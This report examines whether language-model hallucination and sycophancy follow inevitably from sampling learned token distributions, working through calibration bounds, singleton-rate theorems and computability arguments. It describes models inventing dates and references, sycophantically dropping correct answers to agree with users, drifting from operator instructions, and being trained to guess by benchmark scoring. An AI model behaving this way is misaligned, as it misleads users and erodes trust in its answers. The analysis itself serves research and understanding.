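# Whether hallucination and sycophancy are intrinsic to sampling from learned token distributions

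## How a language model produces text, and what it would mean for a failure to be intrinsic

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, a neural network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write this way. They also state falsehoods confidently, invent references, agree with users who are mistaken, and sometimes drop the role an operator has given them. Some researchers think these failures follow from this way of generating text, so that only something outside the model can stop them. Others attribute them to training choices that developers could make differently. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but much of it comes from the word "intrinsic", which covers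 several claims that can be true or false independently.

### From probabilities to text

Take a model that has to continue the words "X was born on", where X is a little-known person whose birthday is 19 August. Suppose, to keep things small, that each continuation is a single token and that only four have any real probability: 4 May has 0.40, 19 August has 0.25, 2 November has 0.20 and "I don't know" has 0.15. That list is the token distribution. For longer stretches of text the probabilities multiply. If the model gives "1970" a probability of 0.4 once "19 August" stands in the text, then "19 August 1970" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. In general:

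P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The numbers come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's parameters to fit a very large body of text, usually 1 to 20 trillion tokens according to Krishnamurthy's *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. If a document reads "X was born on 19 August" and the model gave one of those tokens a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Raising the probability to 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.69. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true, so a document with the wrong date raises the probability of that date in the same way, and "I don't know" gains probability only where documents contain it.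 *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) identifies this as the most basic reason for hallucination, because training aims at a plausible continuation, and a plausible continuation of a question is a confident-looking answer.

When the text contains no information about X's birthday, the logarithm also favors spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates. The loss is then ln 365, about 5.9, every time, which is the best a model without information can do if the text always goes on to give a date. If the model instead put all its probability on one date, its loss would be infinite whenever that date was wrong. The even distribution accurately reflects the model's lack of information, but sampling from it still produces one specific date.

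A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies with which things occur. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, because if simply rescaling some of the probabilities would lower the cross-entropy, training has not yet reached a minimum. A calibrated model can still state many false dates.

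What the reader finally sees depends on the sampling rule. Drawing at random from the distribution as it stands corresponds to a temperature of 1. A lower temperature divides the network's raw scores by a number below 1 before converting them to probabilities, which shifts weight towards the likeliest tokens. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p, sets all others to zero and rescales what remains. Applied to X's birthday, the rules give these results:

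| Sampling rule | 4 May (false) | 19 August (true) | 2 November (false) | "I don't know" | Chance of a false date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 56% | 22% | 14% | 8% | 70% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 47% | 29% | 24% | 0% | 71% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Sharpening the distribution increases the error rate here only because a false date has the highest probability. If the probabilities of 4 May and 19 August were swapped, greedy decoding would always give the correct date, while sampling at temperature 1 would still give a false date in 45% of draws.

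Nucleus sampling addressed a different problem, repetitive and incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model kept repeating the name of a Mexican university when they searched for high-probability text, and wrote gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros" when they sampled from the full distribution. They blamed the gibberish on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that the tail exists because softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives every token a nonzero probability. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding tokens below a probability threshold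 can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, meaning the distribution of the text that the model imitates. This guarantee excludes words that no writer would have put there, but it doesn't prevent false statements.

Constrained decoding also sets some tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, but a fixed rule, such as a grammar or a schema, determines which tokens are removed. A schema that accepts only dates would remove "I don't know" from the example and raise the chance of a false date from 60% to 71%.

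A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Developers then put it through post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization towards answers that people like (commonly RLHF or DPO), and reinforcement learning, often with rewards that a program can verify. Post-training changes the distribution but not the token-by-token procedure. For instance, it might make the model abstain by moving most of the probability after "X was born on" to "I don't know". It can also make the model less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on evaluations, reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

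### The four failures

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which are all wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

Fabrication is hallucination that invents something specific, such as a source, a quotation, a datum, or an action the model supposedly took. When asked for the title of the same author's dissertation, three popular models each produced a different title, and one answer included the detail that he had written it at Harvard in 2005. All fabrications are hallucinations, but a model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text hallucinates without inventing anything. Variation between samples is one practical sign of fabrication. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty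 Estimation in Large Language Models* describes fabrication in short answers as output without supporting knowledge, which tends to change from one attempt to the next. The sign is imperfect because greedy decoding would return the same invented answer each time.

Sycophancy means giving way to a user's view or self-image at the expense of accuracy or candour. Suppose a model answers "19 August" to a neutral question about X, then confirms 4 May when the user writes "I'm fairly sure it was 4 May". Lack of information cannot explain this error, because the same network gave the right date a moment earlier. An answer can also be both sycophantic and fabricated. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, distorted facts to seem to satisfy constraints they could not satisfy. The paper suggests calling this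 "constraint-based sycophancy", though the term fits a little loosely when the user has given an instruction and expressed no opinion.

Identity instability is a model's departure from the character, stated identity or commitments it began with. For example, a tutor bot instructed never to give out solutions might start doing so after forty messages. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), an essay on chatbots as personal advisers, connects the problem to statelessness. The core model processes each call separately, so its "memory" and "personality" are limited to the text in its input, unless the surrounding software stores more. This explains why a promise made in one conversation does not carry over to the next. It explains much less about drift within a single conversation, where the original instructions may still be part of the input.

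### Three claims inside one word

This report asks whether hallucination and sycophancy are intrinsic in the sense that they belong to this way of generating text. Surveys of the field use "intrinsic hallucination" as a technical term for something else, output that contradicts the user's prompt. Bertina and Shakeri say both failures are intrinsic in the report's sense. They call hallucination "a direct consequence of this objective and sampling procedure", trace sycophancy to RLHF, and conclude that both are "structural, not accidental". Their argument combines claims about sampling, fitting and post-training, and each claim needs its own evidence.

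The sampling claim holds that the failure comes from picking tokens at random. The claim would be undermined if the failure persisted under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, or if a model could sample at random without failing. Kalai and colleagues show that the second case is possible in theory. A perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would generate no falsehoods, because it would give every false statement a probability of zero. Randomness may still add errors of its own. *From Loops to Oops*, a study of how models behave under uncertainty, found that random sampling reduced repetition and increased hallucinations, as one would expect wherever the most likely token is the right one and sampling sometimes picks another. A model must output something at every step, but that does not force it to assert something, as a broader version of the sampling claim would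 require. It could always output "I don't know", which is also a string of tokens, and never state a falsehood.

The fitting claim is that the problem arises earlier, because a model fitted well to a finite body of text will give probability to falsehoods wherever the text leaves a matter open. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors for facts that appear only once in the training data. They add in the 2025 version that the result does not depend on word-by-word generation, which is also how people speak. If they are right, a base model that produced whole paragraphs at once would err just as much, and hallucination would be intrinsic to learning a distribution from limited text, but not to sampling tokens. A calibrated base model would count against the fitting claim if it stayed accurate on arbitrary facts that its training text did not contain, or if its errors on obscure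 facts did not change when experimenters changed how often those facts appeared.

The post-training claim is that these failures come from what developers usually do after pretraining. The suggested mechanism for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and preference optimization moves the model towards such answers. For hallucination, Kalai and colleagues point to scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help a model's score, and developers end up selecting models that guess. The claim would be less plausible if base models showed a failure as strongly as their post-trained versions, or if the failure persisted after developers changed what they reward. Even if the claim is well supported, it makes a failure "intrinsic" only in a weak sense, because developers can change the result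 by changing the reward. Establishing a stronger sense would require showing that every workable reward has the same defect.

### Unavoidable error and large error

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls hallucination "mathematically inevitable" for all possible models, a claim that rests partly on computability theory. But a proof that the error rate cannot be zero still allows for a model that gets only one birthday in a billion wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes research that accepts that hallucinations cannot be eliminated in principle, but shows that enough data and suitable algorithms can make them statistically negligible. The paper objects that these results assume the training data represent the world in which the model will be used. This objection is serious for questions about new events, but weaker for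 questions about fixed facts, such as a dead poet's birthday.

A model can lower its error rate by declining to answer more often. If the probability of "I don't know" in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.90 and the other three probabilities shrink in proportion, the chance of a false date at temperature 1 falls from 60% to about 7%, but the chance of the true date also falls, from 25% to about 3%. The claim worth testing is therefore that a model cannot make its error rate small while still answering most of the questions it could answer correctly. Testing this requires measuring how many correct answers the model withholds as well as its rate of false statements.

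### Repairs inside and outside the model

If the failures are intrinsic in a strong sense, repairs within the generative system should not work. Such repairs change the training data, the training or the sampling, but the text still comes from the model's own distribution. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), sorts causes and remedies in nearly the same way, into data, training and inference. An external repair leaves the distribution as it is and adds a separate authority, such as a program that looks X up in a civil registry and blocks the answer "4 May".

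Some repairs are harder to classify as internal or external. In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed, then replaced the answer with an abstention if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models they tried, but it also reduced correct answers. The procedure is an internal repair because it adds software around the model but no outside facts. Constrained decoding is also internal when the rule concerns form, but not when the rule is a list of permitted names or dates, since the list supplies outside facts.

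The same distinction limits a well-known argument that hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues observe that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. This refutes the claim that no system can avoid hallucination. But the system's answers come from the database and calculator, so the example leaves open whether a general model can reach the same reliability through its own distribution.

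Retrieval falls between internal and external repair. A program searches a document collection or the web and inserts what it finds into the prompt. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that the user usually doesn't see the inserted text. The facts come from outside, but the model still generates the answer from its own distribution, now conditioned on a longer text. With the registry entry for X in the prompt, the probability of 19 August might rise from 0.25 to 0.98. The remaining 0.02 would still go to other answers, and no separate check would catch a wrong one before it reached the user.

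## Statistical proofs: why a calibrated model errs on rare facts

A mathematical proof supports the claim that hallucination comes from fitting a model to a limited body of text. Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must state some kinds of falsehood at roughly the rate at which new facts of those kinds keep appearing in text. They later worked with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang to extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

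The proofs concern what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from the rest of the training text. Their example is that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. By contrast, whether 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model can learn the rule from other numbers. In OpenAI's announcement of the later paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference with pet photographs. With enough labelled examples, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to predict a pet's birthday from its picture. They say this is why large models rarely misspell words but still invent dates.

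### Estimating what the text has left out

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, with eight for each of 100 well-known people and one for each of 200 obscure people. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone who has not appeared yet. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates it as the share of statements whose fact occurs exactly once. Here that is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

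The estimate follows from removing one statement at random from the collection and checking whether its subject appears among the other 999. The subject is absent exactly when the statement was a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. The removed statement is as good as a fresh draw from the source, so a fresh draw should also introduce a new person about 20% of the time. The estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements.

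The singletons matter because they show how many people are missing from the collection, and the proofs guarantee errors about those missing people. A model could still memorize all 200 of the singleton birthdays and state them correctly.

### The monofact bound

Kalai and Vempala make the setting as favorable to the model as they can. Every training document is true, contains at most one arbitrary claim, and comes independently from a source that never changes. No user writes a misleading prompt. They also assume that false claims vastly outnumber true ones and that, after training, no unseen claim is more likely to be true than any other, though they can relax the last assumption.

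Calibration here applies to claims rather than tokens. If a calibrated model generates each claim in a group with a probability of about z, those claims should occur in the source with an average frequency of z. Calibration over tokens would be too weak a requirement, because trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, meet it but still mostly produce gibberish.

Under these assumptions the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

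hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The monofact rate is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of a calibrated model. The last two terms are small when the training set is large and false claims are plentiful.

If the monofact rate is 20%, unseen claims will make up about 20% of what the source produces next. A calibrated model must give unseen claims about the same total probability. It may pool claims into groups and give every claim in a group the average frequency, but unseen claims outnumber seen ones so heavily that pooling moves almost no probability between the two. Since the model cannot tell which unseen claims are true, it spreads the 20% over claims that are almost all false.

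Kalai and Vempala show that a better proof could not raise the bound by much. They describe an algorithm that memorizes all the facts in its training data. With probability equal to the monofact rate, it outputs a random unseen claim, and otherwise it outputs a memorized fact. The algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate. They acknowledge that it is useless as a language model, but it is still a counterexample to any much higher bound.

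*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to this work, separates two conclusions that follow from the bound. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate once the missing mass exceeds the error terms. The second is that its hallucination rate is approximately the missing mass. The rate matters more in practice because it shows whether the unavoidable errors are few or many.

The rate also differs between kinds of fact, and Kalai and Vempala prove a version of the bound for each kind. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. A larger training set does not necessarily lower the rate, because in many natural distributions a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows, and developers also remove duplicate documents before training.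 *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training set changed hallucination as the bound predicts.

### Generating valid text and recognizing it

The 2024 proof covers only arbitrary facts and does not include prompts or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues reach a more general result by relating generation to the yes-or-no question of whether a string is a valid output. They show that a calibrated model that would do badly on that question must also generate errors.

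Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. Let p be the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and p̂ the model's learned distribution. The model's error rate, err, is p̂(E), the total probability it assigns to erroneous strings.

The proof next uses the model as a classifier that labels a string "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, and half are drawn uniformly from E. The share that the classifier mislabels is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". Nobody has to build the classifier, since it serves only to measure how well the model's probabilities separate valid strings from errors.

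Finally, let A be the set of all strings above the threshold, and let δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|. This is the difference between the probability that the model gives to those strings as a group and the probability that the training text gives them. The theorem, for the case without prompts, is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

To illustrate these terms, suppose the only plausible strings are 365 statements of X's birthday, one for each date, and that 19 August is correct. The table compares a model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates with one that puts it all on 4 May.

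| Quantity | Even spread over 365 dates | Everything on 4 May |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings, \|V\| | 1 | 1 |
| Erroneous strings, \|E\| | 364 | 364 |
| Strings above the threshold of 1/364 | none | 4 May |
| err_iiv | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| δ | 0 | 1 |
| Lower bound on err | 0.997 | 0 |
| Actual err | 0.997 | 1 |

For the even spread, the bound matches the true error rate almost exactly. For the model fixed on 4 May, the calibration error δ is so large that the bound falls to zero and no longer guarantees any errors, even though every statement the model makes is false.

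The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. The classifier wrongly accepts every erroneous string above the threshold. Each such string has a probability of more than 1/|E| under the model but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the classifier's test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid strings it rejects. Because all of the training text is valid, twice the weight of these mistakes in the test equals the training text's total probability below the threshold. The model's total probability there differs from this by at most δ. Very little of the model's probability there can fall on valid strings, since there are only |V| of them and each receives at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the contributions from above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

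With prompts, the statement is the same except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

Everything now depends on δ, because a model with a large δ can have a low error rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training drives δ towards zero, using the same rescaling argument that explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every string in A by a factor s and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss changes from L(1) to:

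L(s) = L(1) − p(A)·ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this function is p̂(A) − p(A), and its size is δ. A small change in s therefore lowers the loss whenever δ is not zero. For example, if the strings in A make up 60% of the training text and the model gives them a probability of 50%, setting s to 1.5 raises that probability to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.02. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment can be at a minimum only if δ is zero.

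The condition is easy to meet. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero. Common measures of calibration compare probabilities with outcomes at many levels, whereas δ uses a single threshold. An auditor could estimate δ by counting how many training samples and how many of the model's outputs lie above that threshold.

Measurements of a related quantity support the argument. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on question answering, and grouped answers by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. The theorem's premise is therefore better supported for short factual answers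 than for long chains of reasoning.

### The singleton-rate theorem

To get from the general inequality to a number for birthdays, Kalai and colleagues define a model of arbitrary facts with questions. For each prompt c, such as "When was X born?", there is one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others. E_c is the set of wrong answers. The training text gives the correct answer with some probability and otherwise replies "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that receive an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm then produces a model for which:

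err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt. The numerator is 2 because each prompt has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

The main step of the proof is that if X is not in the training data, the model would be the same whatever X's birthday was. We can therefore treat the birthday as chosen after training, so the classifier does no better on it than a coin toss. Its error rate must then be at least about half the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates that mass.

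Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly the best possible. An efficient algorithm exists with a δ of zero and an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong dates, the formulas give these values:

| Training examples, N | Any model errs at a rate of at least | One calibrated algorithm errs at a rate of at most |
|---|---|---|
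| 10⁵ | no guarantee | 0.24 |
| 10⁶ | 0.08 − δ | 0.21 |
| 10⁸ | 0.18 − δ | 0.20 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.19 − δ | 0.20 |

The common summary that a singleton rate of 20% implies at least 20% hallucination is thus accurate only for very large training sets and models with δ near zero. With a million training examples, the theorem's lower bound is less than half that rate, and below roughly 330,000 examples the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound weakens because of slack in the proof, and models trained on less data probably hallucinate no less.

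The percentage refers to responses, on the assumption that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text discusses them. A model would do much better than average on questions about Einstein, and much worse for a genealogist who asks only about people with no public record. Kalai and colleagues say that error rates may be higher when real prompts differ from the training distribution. That seems right for the genealogist, but users who asked mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors.

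The algorithm behind the upper limit also shows why having "I don't know" in the training text does not solve the problem. The algorithm repeats the correct date for anyone in its data. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the text abstains about that person, and otherwise picks a date at random. People who write down a birthday have usually looked it up, so they seldom abstain. A model that matches their rate of abstention answers as often as they do, but without their information. If the text answered questions about obscure people only a tenth of the time, the algorithm would give a false date for no more than a tenth of the obscure people missing from its data.

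### Errors that the singleton rate does not predict

Models make some errors even though the training text contains all the information needed to avoid them. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor models, in which either no setting of the parameters could represent the right answer or training found a bad setting.

Their example of a model that cannot represent the answer is a trigram model. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model predicts from only the last two words, "out of", which are the same in both sentences, so it must give "her mind" the same probability both times. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only two completions, it errs half the time. More training text would not lower this error rate. The result does not depend on calibration, because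 the proof does not need the calibration term δ when every prompt has exactly one correct response.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", with instructions to reply only with the number. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 6 and 7. Language models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered correctly. The two DeepSeek models probably had similar training data, which suggests that the data did not cause the error. R1 also generates text token by token, so its success is evidence against the idea that this method makes such errors unavoidable.

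Kalai and Vempala concede that the singleton rate does not predict invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes, so few publications should occur only once in a large collection of text. They suggest that models may invent references because of limited capacity, since a model has to store many other things in the same parameters. If so, the model failed to retain a title that was in its training data, and a different architecture or training method might help. Looking references up in a database while generating might also help, even if the database were built entirely from the training data. The theorem fits an invented birthday for a private person well, but fabrication as a whole has no single statistical explanation.

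The theorem assumes that the training text is entirely true, so it also leaves out falsehoods that the model copies. Real text contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the rate further, but they do not analyze the effect formally.

### What the proof depends on

The result does not depend on word-by-word generation. Kalai and Vempala point out that the logarithm of a document's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so training on whole documents and training on next tokens have the same objective. The argument also does not refer to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current models, though a transformer may have further weaknesses.

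The argument, however, assumes that outputs are drawn from the fitted distribution without modification. Err is the probability that such a draw is false, which corresponds to sampling at a temperature of 1. A different rule for choosing outputs can give a very different result, even in the theorem's own setting. Suppose 90% of the birthday questions in the training text are answered with a date and the rest with "I don't know". For a person outside the training data, the calibrated algorithm described above gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.10 and each date about 0.0025. Random sampling then yields a false date about 90% of the time. A rule that always takes the most probable complete response yields "I don't know" every time for that person, and it still yields the correct date for people in the training data.

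This does not contradict the theorem, because the rule produces a new distribution. In that distribution, δ is about 0.28 when the singleton rate is 0.2, so the lower bound drops below zero. Greedy decoding can still hallucinate, because it picks one token at a time rather than a complete response. If every date began with the same word, that word would have a probability of 0.90, against 0.10 for the start of "I don't know". Real models also have many ways to phrase an abstention, and they may assign a high probability to one wrong date, as in the example where 4 May had a probability of 0.40. But the calculation shows that a proof about fitted distributions does not automatically apply to every way of using them.

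The proof also requires calibration. By the theorem, err plus δ must be at least the singleton rate, ignoring small terms, so developers can have a low error rate if they accept a large δ. A program that recited random documents from an error-free training set would never state a falsehood, but its δ would equal the missing mass, about 0.2 in the example, and its cross-entropy loss would be infinite on the first new document. The system that consults a database and a calculator and otherwise abstains also avoids error by being miscalibrated, since it replies "I don't know" far more often than that phrase appears in its training text.

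δ measures how far a model departs from its training text, so a large δ need not be a defect for someone asking questions. A model that answered whenever it had the information and abstained whenever it did not would have a large δ while representing its own knowledge accurately. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They add that abstaining does not require a large model. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with partial knowledge must estimate how reliable that knowledge is. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned against reading their bound as proof of inevitability. Their theorem applies only to calibrated models, a condition that readers of the paper's title can miss even though "Calibrated" is its first word.

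The theorem's idealized setting differs from real training text, which contains near-duplicates, changes over time and puts many facts in one document. Kalai and Vempala allow that some of this could lower the minimum rate of hallucination, for instance if models err less when documents contain several facts. Many facts are also only partly arbitrary. A person's name and nationality give clues to their likely birth year, and a model that learned such patterns would guess better than the theorem assumes. The bound is most convincing for facts like the day and month of a birthday, where patterns are weak and there are many possible wrong answers.

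### Post-trained models, sycophancy and identity

The theorem gives little information about the chatbots people use, because post-training changes δ. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased expected calibration error, a standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks conversation turns, brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8%. The paper doesn't measure δ, but given these results, we can't safely assume that δ stays near zero after tuning.

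The loss of calibration also took the form of overconfidence, which does not help. Like the model fixed on 4 May, an overconfident model errs even though no theorem says it must. Kalai and colleagues instead use their argument about grading to explain why hallucination persists in post-trained models.

Sycophancy lies outside the proof for another reason. A model that abandons a correct birthday to match a user's guess has learned the fact, so the singleton rate has no bearing on the error. The general inequality could cover sycophancy, because E can be any set of erroneous responses. But a useful bound would require showing that the model's probabilities fail to separate sycophantic responses from candid ones, and the arbitrary-facts argument gives no reason to expect that. Flattery that contains no false statement would need a different definition of error.

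Much the same applies to identity instability. The character a model should keep, or the instruction it should follow, is usually written in its prompt. Kalai and Vempala discuss a comparable case, in which a model's summary or translation adds something that is not in the source document. They see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, because anyone who can detect them by comparing the output with the document can filter them out. Similarly, when a tutor bot gives away a solution after being told not to, its output can be checked against the instruction.

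## Computability proofs and arguments from architecture

The statistical bounds allow for a model that avoids errors by abstaining or by departing from its training text. Other researchers make the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its data, training or calibration. Some argue from the limits of computation, others from the structure of the transformer.

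### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computer program that takes a string and always returns a string. They assume a ground truth, a computable function f that gives the one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input. Any disagreement counts as a hallucination, including a garbled answer or an "I don't know".

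The proof lists models in rows and questions in columns. Here the answers are numbers:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **1** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **6** |
| Ground truth A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Ground truth B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each answer in ground truth A is the bold answer on the diagonal plus 1, so Model 0 is wrong on question 0, Model 1 on question 1, and so on. Model 2 gets question 0 right but is still wrong on question 2. The full table continues forever to the right and downwards, and every model in it gives at least one wrong answer.

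More training does not help, because each stage of training has its own row. One row holds a model trained on no examples, another holds the same model after one example, and so on. The examples come from f, but this isn't circular because the model in row k has been trained on at most the answers to questions 0 to k − 1, which are already fixed when the construction reaches question k.

Ground truth B makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. The correct answer to question i is defined as the smallest positive number that none of Models 0 to i gives, so Model k is wrong on question k and every later question.

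If a program can list the models, a program can also compute these ground truths. Xu and colleagues say this condition holds for all current models because they run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For any other computable model, they apply the argument to a list containing only that model, so the ground truth it fails to match depends on the model.

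The proof shows nothing about sampling because it treats a model as a fixed function from inputs to outputs, which fits greedy decoding but leaves out random choice. It doesn't depend on neural networks either, since the same argument applies to a chess engine or a spreadsheet. It even applies to a person, because one could list the answer she would give to each question and then define a ground truth that differs from her answers.

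The ground truth is also artificial, because it is defined to differ from the models' outputs. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination is inevitable there too. But the only result that carries over is that each model fails to match some function, and the proof does not connect that function with birthdays or court cases. A sycophantic false answer would count as a disagreement with f, but the proof gives no reason to expect more errors on prompts where a user pushes back than on others.

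Xu and colleagues do offer more natural examples, such as listing every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet. This takes at least on the order of 2ⁿ steps, so no polynomial-time model can do it for every n. At n = 20, the list has 1,048,576 entries. This limit on computing time applies to all programs, and a model could respond to it by declining. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count its refusals as errors. They restrict the practical claim to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data.

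They also exempt models that consult a knowledge base, because these receive information about f beyond the training examples. The exemption holds only if the knowledge base contains the answers in question. A model with a fixed database attached is still a program, so it would be another row in the table.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version of this result and argue that it has no practical importance. In their version, a single ground truth makes every computable model fail on infinitely many inputs. They build this ground truth the same way as ground truth B, but from a list of all computable models. No program can compute it, because any program that did would itself be on the list.

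A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail very rarely. Suppose users ask question i with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, and a model answers questions 0 to 29 correctly and every later question wrongly. It fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is 1/2³⁰, about one in a billion.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of a wrong answer below any chosen level, for any ground truth and any distribution of questions. There must be enough training examples, their questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. Working out in advance how many examples are enough also requires some knowledge of how long the questions are.

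Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a method they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question with its answer. It returns the stored answer if the question appears again, and an empty string otherwise. If 99.5% of questions have at most 20 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, their formula requires about 10³⁴ examples for 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Current models train on around 10¹³ tokens. They also prove that, in the worst case, every method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They do not take this worst-case requirement as an estimate of what real models need, and they conclude that a useful theory has to assume some of the regularities of natural language.

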